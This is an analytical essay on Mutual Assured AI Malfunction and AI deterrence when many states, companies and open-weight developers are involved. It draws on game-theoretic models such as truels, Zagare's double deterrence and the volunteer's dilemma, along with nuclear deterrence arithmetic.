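# AI deterrence among many states, companies and open-weight developers

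## What is AI deterrence, and why does the number of players matter?

Deterrence means discouraging an action by convincing the other side that the costs or the chance of failure will outweigh the gain. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other in reply to a nuclear attack, an arrangement strategists called Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). AI deterrence applies this idea to AI development. A state that fears a rival's most advanced AI project threatens to disable it, hoping the rival will decide not to pursue it.

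The best-known version of AI deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in March 2025. The proposal and most critiques of it focus mainly on the United States and China. But private companies build the leading systems, some developers publish their models for anyone to run, allies host data centres, and several other states have reason to worry about who wins. Threats that might deter two governments may not deter all of these actors.

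### What a threat needs in order to work

The game theorist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, defines the two main properties of a threat in terms of the players' preferences. A threat is credible if its maker would prefer to carry it out when challenged, and capable if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than if the target had not acted. A threat can easily have one property without the other. A small country's threat to embargo a superpower may be credible but not capable, because the superpower would barely notice the embargo. A threat of a nuclear strike over a fishing dispute would be capable, since the strike would do great harm, but nobody would believe it.

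In Zagare's models, capability is necessary but not sufficient for deterrence, and credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the simplest model, a challenger decides whether to demand a change, a defender decides whether to resist, and if the defender resists, the challenger holds firm or backs down. If the challenger would rather fight than accept the status quo, it makes its demand whatever the defender is willing to do, so even a perfectly credible threat fails. If both sides regard a fight as the worst outcome, neither threat is credible, but the status quo still holds because the challenger can see that the defender would resist, knowing that the challenger would then back down. If only the challenger prefers fighting to backing down, the defender gives in.

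The result of a threat depends on the target's preferences at least as much as on the threatener's resolve. A threat is capable only against a particular target with particular hopes and fears, and each new player has its own.

The target must also understand the threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line, the point at which the threat takes effect. Nobody should be able to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the deterrer must be able to see when somebody crosses it and say clearly where it is. The other four concern the deterrer's ability and willingness to carry out the threat, whether the penalty outweighs the gain, and whether the target weighs the two at all. MIRI also distinguishes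 deterrence by denial, which threatens to make the action fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty greater than the gain even if the action succeeds.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their argument starts with a state that learns a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival kept control of it, the rival could develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Promises would do little to reassure other states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*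 that Russia would take no comfort from a US assurance of peaceful use. The problem is urgent because of a possible "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and a small lead grows into one that nobody can close.

The same fear gives each side a reason to race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this reasoning, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. An effective threat of sabotage would change this, because a country would no longer gain by racing alone.

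Frontier projects are also easy to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of specialised chips, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Sabotage here means any deliberate disabling of a project, from covert tampering with a training run to a military strike. Under the proposal, states would escalate slowly through these options, giving the target chances to stop.

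MAD threatens revenge for an attack. Under MAIM a rival would disable the project before it produced anything, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. The difference lets them set aside two requirements of nuclear deterrence. A state needs no guaranteed ability to retaliate, they argue, and nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing the project deters whoever the saboteur may be. (The scheme is for states. For terrorists the original paper relies mainly on keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities out of their hands.)

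Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubted that the threat would bite. A state that halts its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage loses it too, so it may as well try. In Zagare's terms the threat is not capable. Let *h* be what halting is worth to the target, *s* the value of trying and suffering sabotage, *w* the value of succeeding, and *p* the chance that sabotage works. The target holds back only if

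*p*(*h* − *s*) > (1 − *p*)(*w* − *h*)

If *s* equals *h*, as the objection claims, the left side is zero and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that *s* is well below *h*. A state that presses on must spend heavily on hardening its sites, reveals its intentions, and invites steps harsher than the loss of a data centre. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, especially recursion, might also steer it towards safer ones. They are right that *s* is below *h*, but it is harder to show that the gap is large enough to deter a state when the prize is world domination. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the gap must exceed a ninth of the prize. If it works half the time, the gap must exceed the whole prize.

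Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into conditions, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. China must expect that a US monopoly on superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is about 70% likely. It must then act on that fear, with attacks that delay US work by at least six months (60%). And the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but the conditions are hard to avoid. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, had earlier stated them as preferences: China would rather risk war than accept domination, and the United States would rather concede some ground on AI than fight. These preferences match Zagare's definitions of a credible threat and a capable one almost exactly.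 Delaney also treats each country as a single decision-maker, while granting that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States.

Red lines are the weakest point of the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja propose recursion as the line and expect it to take months to years. They add that vague lines can also deter; for example, no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack on US infrastructure must be to provoke a nuclear response. MIRI worries that AI will take over research gradually, so a state could advance without taking any single step that would justify an attack. Inspections would help, but under MAIM it is the threat of sabotage that gets states to accept them, and that threat is weak until rivals can see what is going on. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, warns that a government may miss a real breakthrough,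 or mistake ordinary work for one and attack needlessly.

Some critics would drop the threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI work, while each disperses and hardens its own. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise seeks to deter conflict by making the AI industry resilient. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, want states to avoid drastic hardening, because the threat depends on data centres remaining exposed.

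Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that security must be strong enough to stop non-state groups from obtaining the technology but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage it. The range of security levels that meets both conditions may be wide if the only actors are two superpowers and many amateurs. It probably narrows if there are also actors of intermediate ability, such as mid-sized intelligence services and skilled criminal gangs.

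### From proposal to policy

Stopping a rival's AI project by force or threat has since become an ordinary subject of policy debate. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on the rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Its nine recommendations include running a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China develops it first. The report's summary does not call for military strikes.

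According to press accounts of an online event, Stokes urged US agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, among them strikes on Chinese data centres. The written recommendation is narrower, since it calls for an exercise that could find that intervention makes no sense. CNAS also considers the stakes lower than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a state would first have to convert it into wealth, military power and influence, and might fail. If so, a rival has less to fear, and its threat to start a fight over AGI is less credible.

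RAND was already running similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants work through an acute AI-related crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Other proposals rely on milder threats. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never sign a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

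### What changes with more players

All of this concerns one pair of states. A group of *n* players contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three players form 3 pairs and ten form 45. If each pair independently had a 99% chance of getting through a year without an attack, the chance that every pair did so would be 97% with three players and 64% with ten. This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because many pairs, such as France and Germany, are friendly and unlikely to sabotage each other's data centres. It may be too optimistic in another, because one attack can lead to others. Deterrence theory has concentrated on pairs, as Zagare (2023) acknowledges in *Double deterrence*, but a defender facing two possible challengers has to consider that one may act only because the other has.

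More players also mean more potential saboteurs. Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that a sufficiently worried rival will act. When many states are watching, at least one is more likely to detect a dash for superintelligence, or to wrongly believe that one is under way. A single mistaken government can start a conflict, even if it isn't a leading AI power. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

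More players also make it harder to assign blame for sabotage. If a Chinese training run fails mysteriously in a world of two powers, China knows whom to suspect. With ten powers it has nine suspects, and a third state might even hope that China picks the wrong one. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage ends a project no matter who carries it out, so the threat to the project may remain even if the saboteur is anonymous. But not knowing who did it could lead to conflict between the victim and the suspects. Governments face the same problem earlier, when they must decide who is answerable for a project before threatening anyone over it.

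Some actors have nothing a deterrer can effectively attack. Sabotage works against a data centre at a known location, but it does little against model files that thousands of people have already copied, or against a group that rents its computing power and has no territory to lose. A deterrer has no capable threat to make directly against such actors, and by Zagare's reasoning deterrence then fails no matter how determined the deterrer is.

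The United States and China are the leading players, and their companies are far ahead of all others, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. The gap between the two countries was probably only months in 2025, by an estimate that Hendrycks and Khoja cite. Private companies build the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, Barnett and Scher note. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms made their own commitments towards a slowdown, which Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Their open models are increasingly capable, and CNAS (2026)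 lists how to regulate them among the open questions for US policy. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) can use and modify it. Other players include Russia, the allies that host data centres, and the middle powers, which have real economic, military or supply-chain weight but don't lead in frontier AI. The middle powers may have threats of their own to make. Terrorist and criminal groups hold no territory and may need only a copy of someone else's model.

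## What do three-player models of deterrence show?

The simplest model of a three-sided conflict is the truel, a duel with a third gunman. It shows how a third player changes which opponent it is best to attack and who benefits, though it isn't strictly a model of deterrence because everyone starts out wanting to shoot. Models of rivalry among three nuclear powers come closer because they include demands, threats and the option of giving in, but they differ on how much the third player matters.

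### The truel

Three players, A, B and C, hit their targets 4/5, 3/5 and 2/5 of the time. On each turn, a survivor chosen at random, with equal odds, fires. A hit removes the target, and the last player left wins. The economist Martin Shubik proposed this version in 1954, and Ferguson analyzes the same hit rates in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*.

Once two players remain, each is equally likely to fire next and a miss changes nothing, so a player's chance of winning is its hit rate divided by the sum of the two hit rates. A therefore beats B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 3/5.

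While all three players are alive, each shoots at the stronger of its two opponents, because it would rather face the weaker one in the final duel. A shoots at B, B and C shoot at A, and nobody shoots at C.

The hit rates stand in the ratio 4:3:2, so A scores the first hit with probability 4/9, which removes B. With probability 5/9 the first hit comes from B or C, which removes A. The chances of winning the whole truel are then:

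- A must score first and then beat C: 4/9 × 2/3 = 8/27.
- B needs A to go out first and must then beat C: 5/9 × 3/5 = 9/27.
- C always reaches the final duel, against A or against B: 4/9 × 1/3 + 5/9 × 2/5 = 10/27.

A, the best shot, has the lowest chance of the three. If the players picked their targets at random, their chances would follow their hit rates, at 12/27 for A, 9/27 for B and 6/27 for C. When everyone aims sensibly, A's chance falls to 8/27, C's rises to 10/27 and B's stays at 9/27.

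Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* shows that this pattern of aiming is the only equilibrium of the random-order truel, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. With more players, all the others aim at the best shot, whose chances fall further. But being the best shot is a handicap mainly when the others are nearly as accurate. With hit rates of 4/5, 3/10 and 1/5, A wins 49% of the time and C only 28%. In a league where every possible trio from a varied population played, the best shots won most often.

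Ferguson also considers a version in which the players choose their own hit rates, one after another, before the shooting starts. The first player chooses 1/2, although perfect aim is available. The second chooses perfect aim, and the third chooses slightly less than 1/2. Their chances of winning are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. The danger of being the best shot deters the first player from choosing perfect aim without anyone making a threat, though it doesn't deter the second.

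### Firing order, holding fire and ammunition

If the players take turns in a fixed order, the weakest, C, can often do even better by shooting into the ground. The two stronger players fight each other, and whoever survives has just fired, so C gets the first shot in the final duel. That raises C's chance of beating A from 33% to 45%, and of beating B from 40% to 53%. Ferguson gives the overall chances of winning, averaged over who starts, as 33% for A, 19% for B and 48% for C. In *Truels and strategies for survival*, Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) simulated a million truels for each of many combinations of hit rates, with the strongest player never missing. Holding fire greatly widened the range of hit rates in which the weakest player was the most likely to win. If the order is random, C can't gain the first shot by holding fire, and should fire at A.

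Waiting can also be a mistake when players fire in a fixed order, if the strongest player is far ahead. *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives a condition on the three hit rates that determines when this happens. For example, A, B and C might have hit rates of 1, 1/5 and 1/10 and fire in the order C, B, A. If C holds fire, B will probably miss, A will then remove B, and C will have one shot at A with a 1/10 chance of hitting. C wins 15.1% of the time by holding fire and 16.5% by firing at A from the start. According to *Quantum two and three person duels*, a limit on the number of rounds can also make waiting a mistake, because at some stage the weakest player may do better to help the middle one remove the strongest.

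The two stronger players can sometimes take away the weakest player's advantage. In the version studied in *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the game ends with nothing for anyone if all three hold fire in a row. The two stronger players move first, so by both holding fire they can force the weakest to shoot at one of them. In one such equilibrium, the strongest player survives most often. This equilibrium requires that firing order, and the game also has the familiar equilibrium in which the two stronger players shoot at each other.

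Limited ammunition changes the number of survivors. In *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) analyse players who never miss. Each wants first to survive, then to have as few opponents as possible survive, and lastly to outlive one particular opponent rather than the other. If they fire once each in a fixed order, two usually survive. The last player could shoot someone without being shot in return, and would do so, so the second player shoots the last player first. The exception is when the second and third players both most want the first one gone, in which case only one survives. With more rounds in a fixed order, exactly one player survives. If everyone fires at once over several rounds, nobody survives.

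### When restraint is stable

It is not an equilibrium for all three players to hold their fire in any of these games. If two players hold their fire, the third does better by shooting one of them, because it then has one opponent instead of two.

Bossert and colleagues then apply a different test. An outcome is in the core if no player, pair or larger group could do better by breaking away. A group counts as able to do better only if its members can secure the gain against whatever the outsiders do. When all three fire at the same moment, mutual restraint passes. Suppose C thinks of shooting A. B might be shooting C in the same round, so C cannot be sure of surviving, let alone of gaining. (The paper uses two versions of the test, which differ in how much the outsiders know, and restraint passes both.)

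Restraint fails the test when the players fire in a fixed order, because the first two can agree that the first will shoot the third, who dies before getting a turn. Restraint is stable in the simultaneous game because an attacker always risks being hit.

The core assumes that the players can make and enforce an agreement, which is hard in international politics. Bossert and colleagues still think restraint is plausible in a long simultaneous truel if the players can talk, because a lone defector would face the other survivor in a duel in the next round and both would die.

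### Two challengers and one defender

Zagare's Double Deterrence Game has a defender who likes the status quo and two challengers who don't. If the challengers pursue separate disputes, or act as a single alliance, two-player theory already covers them. The new case is a second challenger that comes in only after the first has upset things. The moves are:

1. The first challenger makes a demand or does nothing. If it does nothing, the status quo holds.
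2. The defender complies or defies.
3. If the defender complies, the second challenger can make a demand of its own, and the defender yields to it or fights.
4. If the defender defies, the first challenger backs down or presses on. If it presses on, the second challenger stays out or joins in against the defender.

Zagare then sorts the players by preference. Staunch and Semi-Staunch defenders would rather fight both challengers than give in to the first, while Submissive and Semi-Submissive ones would rather give in. Once only the second challenger is left, however, a Semi-Staunch defender yields and a Semi-Submissive one fights. A Determined first challenger presses on when the defender defies it, a Hesitant one backs down, and a Cautious one presses on only if it expects the second challenger to join. An Opportunistic second challenger joins a fight already under way, and a Reluctant one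 does not. A Persistent second challenger is willing to risk a fight of its own, and a Restrained one is not. The second challenger has one trait from each of these two pairs, and Zagare allows three of the four combinations, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 games.

If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, the results are as follows:

| First challenger | Defender would fight rather than give in to it | Defender would rather give in |
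|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | Status quo holds | Status quo holds |
| Determined | Status quo holds | Deterrence fails |
| Cautious | Status quo holds | Deterrence fails if the second challenger would join in, and holds if it wouldn't |

The status quo holds in 26 of the 36 games. Deterrence fails in the other ten, and an opportunistic second challenger causes four of those failures. The second challenger's type affects whether deterrence succeeds only when the first challenger is Cautious and the defender would give in. These counts don't measure how common each type is among real governments.

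Zagare next supposes that players are unsure of each other's preferences, and finds five kinds of equilibrium in a simplified version with one challenger. If the defender's threat is credible enough, nobody challenges it (Certain Deterrence). If the threat has little credibility, a challenger that is probably Hesitant sometimes bluffs, though the status quo usually survives, while one that is probably Determined attacks and deterrence always fails. At intermediate levels of credibility there is a Separating equilibrium, in which only Determined challengers make demands. The fifth, Steadfast Deterrence, preserves the status quo because the challenger expects even a Submissive defender to resist, but whenever it exists, so does one of the three equilibria in which deterrence can fail.

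The second challenger matters most when credibility is moderate. A Cautious first challenger might then either challenge or hold back, and its guess about whether the second will join may decide which. Zagare places this dangerous range just before or after a rising challenger reaches parity with the defender.

Zagare's main conclusion, which surprised him, is that a defender facing two independent challengers should concentrate on deterring whichever would move first, even if it is the weaker one. The second challenger gets an opportunity only if the first one acts.

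The conclusion rests on an assumption that Zagare flags for further study, that a Staunch defender would fight both challengers rather than give in to one. Many governments would probably fight one major power but make concessions to avoid fighting two. If such a defender faces a Determined first challenger and the second would join in, the defender gives way, and the first challenger, knowing this, makes its demand. If the second would stay out, the defender resists and the status quo holds. The second challenger's choice then decides the outcome whether the first is Determined or Cautious, and Zagare's advice to concentrate on the first looks much weaker.

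### Three nuclear powers

Counting warheads gives a gloomier picture. In a 2022 essay posted by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, the strategist Andrew Krepinevich considered what would happen if China caught up with the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each, the limit then in force under the New START treaty. Each country would face 3,100 warheads from its two rivals combined. If the United States built up to 3,100 to match them, Russia would probably want the same, and China would not give up its new equality.

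Three powers cannot each match the combined arsenals of the other two unless none of them has any weapons. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the arsenals, then *x* = *y* + *z*, *y* = *x* + *z* and *z* = *x* + *y*. Adding these equations gives a total equal to twice itself, so the total must be zero. Even two of the powers cannot both do this if the third has any weapons.

Krepinevich makes a similar point about retaliation. In the 1960s the US defence secretary Robert McNamara estimated that destroying the Soviet Union as a functioning society would take 400 surviving weapons. A country facing two attackers would need 800, because using 400 against one would leave it nothing to hold off the other. It would arguably also need to start with an arsenal twice as large.

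An arms race can also grow without limit among three countries even if it would not between any two of them. MacKay (2018) recalls this result, by the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, in *When Lanchester met Richardson*. Suppose each country adds 0.6 units of arms for every unit a rival holds and sheds one for every unit of its own. With two countries, each unit leads to 0.6 units added and one shed, so the total shrinks. With three, each unit leads the two rivals to add 1.2 units between them, so the total keeps growing.

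Cioffi-Revilla's *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* (2024) argues that no level of armament can support stable deterrence among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances. It proposes a mix of military and diplomatic measures that would work together as an international security regime. *Asymmetric Core*, by the US Air Force planning staff AFSTRAT A5, goes further. It argues that simultaneous global stability among three major nuclear powers is mathematically impossible once smaller regional nuclear powers exist, because no coalition is then stable. Such claims depend heavily on the rules of the game. In the truels (three-player duels) of Bossert and colleagues, the firing order and who dislikes whom determine whether the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on for its members, is empty.

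The claim about armament levels is true if each country has to match its rivals combined. It is much less convincing if each needs only a force that can survive an attack and retaliate. If a country wants *R* surviving weapons for each of *m* rivals, and a fraction *s* of its force survives the worst attack, it needs *mR*/*s* weapons. In Krepinevich's example, 400 out of 1,550 survive, so *s* is about 26% and a country facing two rivals needs 3,100. If most of the force were safely at sea and 75% survived, about 1,070 would be enough, and a rival's buildup would matter only if it made the force easier to destroy. Krepinevich accepts that submarines are hard to find, but points out that they must eventually return to port.

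Payne (2016) reports still lower estimates of how many warheads would be enough for the US. One proposal was for 400–500, and an assessment by US Air Force personnel arrived at 311. Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a study for US Strategic Command, also disputes the idea that a third peer overturns deterrence theory. In her account, a third peer changes the structure of the problem, but many crises would not be three-sided. In a war over Taiwan, Russia might stay out, wait for an opportunity, or be pursuing a separate dispute over Ukraine. Treating every crisis as a fight with both Russia and China could provoke the escalation that planners hope to avoid. Zagare was one of the experts she consulted, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

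A third power may even discourage an attack. A country that fires much of its arsenal at one rival exposes itself to the other, and Krepinevich grants that this seems to reduce the incentive to strike first. But he worries about a crisis in which a country expects to be hit anyway. That country would have two reasons to strike first, because a successful attack on it would leave it weaker against both rivals.

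### What carries over to AI

In the truel, a hit removes a player for good, whereas the owner of a sabotaged AI project loses time and money but can rebuild. Amengual and Toral studied a variant in which a successful shot converts the target to the shooter's opinion instead of eliminating it. With hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the strongest player's opinion prevails 38.6% of the time and the weakest's 23.4%. In the ordinary truel with the same hit rates, the strongest player wins 29.0% of the time and the weakest 36.2%. Sabotage doesn't convert its target either, but the weakest player's advantage in the ordinary truel clearly owes a lot to the fact that hits are permanent.

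A laggard can still gain when the leaders delay each other. Suppose the United States is 12 months from superintelligence, China 18 and a third state 30. If the two leaders sabotage each other and each loses a year, they are 24 and 30 months away, and the United States still leads. If they do it again, they are 36 and 42 months away, and the third state leads without having attacked anyone. It takes the lead once each leader has lost more than 18 months, the initial gap between the United States and the third state. This is the AI version of Shubik's suggestion that a weaker country can profit from a conflict between two stronger ones.

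In the same example, striking only one leader may be futile. If the third state delays the US project by a year, China leads with 18 months to go, and the third state is no closer to the front. A government that fears a monopoly by anyone would have to sabotage both projects. The runner-up may also be another company in the same country, so a saboteur trying to slow the United States might need to disable several projects at once. This makes threats of sabotage less credible, because carrying them out achieves less, and each leader has to consider who would take the lead.

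How soon a third party could benefit depends on how far behind it is. If the leading companies in the United States and China are years ahead of everyone else, months of mutual sabotage won't change the order. But that gap could narrow. Wildeford argues that stolen models could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. The same would be true of any state with good enough spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that operations well short of stealing a model's weights could erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. The leaders could also turn on a third state as it got closer, or stop attacking each other, much as the two best shots do in the equilibrium that favours the strongest.

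Waiting is riskier in an AI race than in the truel. C can stand aside for as long as A and B keep missing, but a state that waits too long may find that a rival has superintelligence. An AI race is closer to a truel with limited rounds, or one in which one player is far ahead. In those versions, the weakest player does better to help the second-strongest against the strongest. Smaller states might then pass intelligence to the runner-up or help it sabotage the leader. The truel also leaves out harm to bystanders, but a war between the United States and China would do great damage to countries that had stayed out of it.

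The outcome also depends heavily on what governments want. MacKay describes a truel between armies, in which each divides its fire between the other two. If each tries to finish as far ahead of the others as possible, either one army is strong enough to beat the other two combined or all three are destroyed. If each cares only about reducing its own immediate losses, two of them fight each other and the weakest benefits. States that see superintelligence as a route to world domination resemble the first kind of army, and those that mainly want to avoid being attacked resemble the second. Weak states can therefore rely less on this advantage when governments seek domination.

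The results on restraint are somewhat more encouraging. A state that has lost a data centre can still retaliate, by sabotage or other means, so AI rivalry looks more like the simultaneous truel, where restraint is in the core, than the truel in which the first two players can eliminate the third without retaliation. But the victim must know who attacked in order to retaliate, and restraint in the core still depends on an enforceable agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. Based on an earlier race model, it suggests that extra players would shrink the range of cases in which a moratorium is rational, but it leaves the calculation for more than two players to future work.

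Zagare's result applies only partly to AI. The gap between the United States and China is small, so they are probably near the parity at which a second challenger matters most. But Zagare assumes that every deterrent threat is capable, which critics of AI sabotage dispute. His second challenger also moves only after the first, while several states may be pursuing frontier AI at the same time.

The nuclear arithmetic fits AI least well, because a country doesn't need as many hackers as its rivals combined to disable their data centres. It may still run short of ways to attack, since a secret flaw in widely used software is much less useful after its first use, and a state that uses its best one against China may have nothing ready for the next project. The argument for a secure retaliatory force does apply, with nuclear weapons still providing that force. Wildeford thinks states could probably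 harden their nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike without leading in superintelligence. If so, a third state has less to fear from losing the race, and less reason to risk a war by sabotaging the winner.

Barnett and Scher write that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to disrupt it. Two states have two such relationships, one in each direction, while three states have six. Barnett and Scher suggest that monitoring, together with limits on AI infrastructure, could help by lengthening the time a state would need for a sudden dash. But if only the two leading states accepted the limits, each would give up some of its lead over the third, so they would have good reason to insist that the third state accept them too.

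## Who carries out the threat when many states could?

According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a state can expect to lose its AI project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. Taken literally, this means every extra rival strengthens the threat. Suppose each of *n* rivals independently has a 30% chance of sabotaging a project. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7^*n*, which is 30% for one rival, 51% for two and 83% for five.

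The assumption that the five rivals decide independently is a strong one. If the same fear, such as fear of American nuclear retaliation, holds them all back, the chance that at least one acts is little higher than with a single rival. Governments also watch each other, and one that expects another to act has a reason not to act itself.

### Leaving it to someone else

A state that sabotages an AI project risks retaliation and uses up secret software flaws it could have saved for later. Every state that feared the project benefits, including those that did nothing.

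Two states in this position are playing chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Here, swerving means carrying out the sabotage, and crashing means letting the project succeed. Of the several ways to extend chicken to more players, the best fit is Diekmann's (1985) *Volunteer's Dilemma*, in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit for the whole group.

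Let *B* be the benefit to each state if somebody stops the project, and *c* the cost to a state that acts, with *c* smaller than *B*. Each state abstains with probability *q*. A state that acts gets *B* − *c* for certain. A state that abstains gets *B* unless the other *n* − 1 states all abstain too, so it expects *B*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). If one of these were larger, every state would make the same choice, and that can't be an equilibrium: if everyone acted, each would rather abstain, and if everyone abstained, each would rather act. The two must therefore be equal, which gives

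*q* = (*c*/*B*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*.

Suppose acting costs a quarter of what it is worth (*c*/*B* = 0.25). With two rivals, each acts with probability 75%, and the chance that neither does is 6%. With five, each acts with probability 29%, and the chance that nobody does is 18%. That chance approaches 25% as the number of rivals grows. A single rival always acts, because it can't leave the job to anyone else. Additional rivals therefore weaken the threat, and MAIM is best suited to a world with two superpowers, where each project has one serious rival.

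Deterrence is harder when there is a chance that no rival will attempt sabotage. If sabotage is certain to be attempted and works nine times in ten, it deters the owner when being sabotaged is worse than halting by more than a ninth of the prize. With five rivals and an 18% chance that none of them tries, the chance of successful sabotage falls from 90% to 74%, and the loss must exceed about a third of the prize.

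The loss a state takes by acting matters even more than the number of rivals, and it varies greatly among the forms of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues list. If the loss from quiet tampering is 5% of the gain, five rivals all abstain only 2% of the time. If the loss from a missile strike is 75% of the gain, they all abstain 70% of the time. Free-riding is therefore mild for deniable sabotage with small losses and severe for sabotage with large losses, which states would need against a target that had protected itself from hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also argue that anonymous sabotage still deters, and anonymity should reduce free-riding because a saboteur that nobody can identify has less to fear.

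A defender of MAIM could reply that *B* is national survival, so any reasonable cost is small by comparison. If the cost is 1% of the benefit, the chance that five rivals all abstain is 0.3%. This is a good reply as long as the worst likely retaliation is economic or digital. If the target might retaliate with nuclear weapons, the cost also includes a risk to national survival, and may no longer be small compared with *B*.

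### Who goes first

There are also *n* equilibria in which one particular state always acts and the others never do. According to *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), earlier work found that when costs differ and everyone knows them, the player best placed to volunteer does so immediately. China has more to fear from an American monopoly than most countries and more means to prevent one, so others might leave it to China to stop an American project. Extra rivals would then not change the strength of the threat.

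Governments hide their cyber capabilities, however, so they may not know who is best placed to act. Each could wait for another to move while the project goes on. The order in which states decide can matter too. In the model in Konrad (2024), *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, each player can neutralise some raiders before a raid, and the fewest raids occur when players decide in order from the least attractive target to the most attractive.

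Diekmann finds a definite answer to what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. Without communication, each state's expected payoff at the equilibrium is only *B* − *c*, which it could have guaranteed itself by acting alone. Communication is harder for states planning sabotage than for most groups, because each additional government that knows of a plan gives the target another way to learn of it.

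Acting together can also lower each state's cost of sabotage. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* sets the benefit at 1 and has each of *k* volunteers bear a cost of *c*^*k*, so a cost of 0.25 for a lone volunteer falls to about 0.06 each for two. The paper's main example is naval patrols against pirates, where each country needs to guard only part of the sea. When volunteering alone costs 0.25, the chance that nobody volunteers in the model is below 1% for any number of players. When that cost is close to the benefit, larger groups still do worse. Several states that sabotage a project together may share the blame, which would make retaliation against any one of them less likely. But costs probably don't fall as steeply as in this model, because uncoordinated hackers from different countries could easily expose each other.

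Large groups also do better in laboratory experiments than Diekmann's equilibrium predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as theory predicts. But outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, which contradicts it. Adding some randomness to people's choices in the model explains the difference, since in a large group somebody is likely to volunteer even when it isn't in their interest. This randomness helps the group in a laboratory, but among states it could mean that a government launches an attack for no good reason.

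### Acting on a false alarm

Rivals have to judge from outside whether a project is dangerous, and some will get it wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all, estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic member favours it. If each member has an independent probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* members does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

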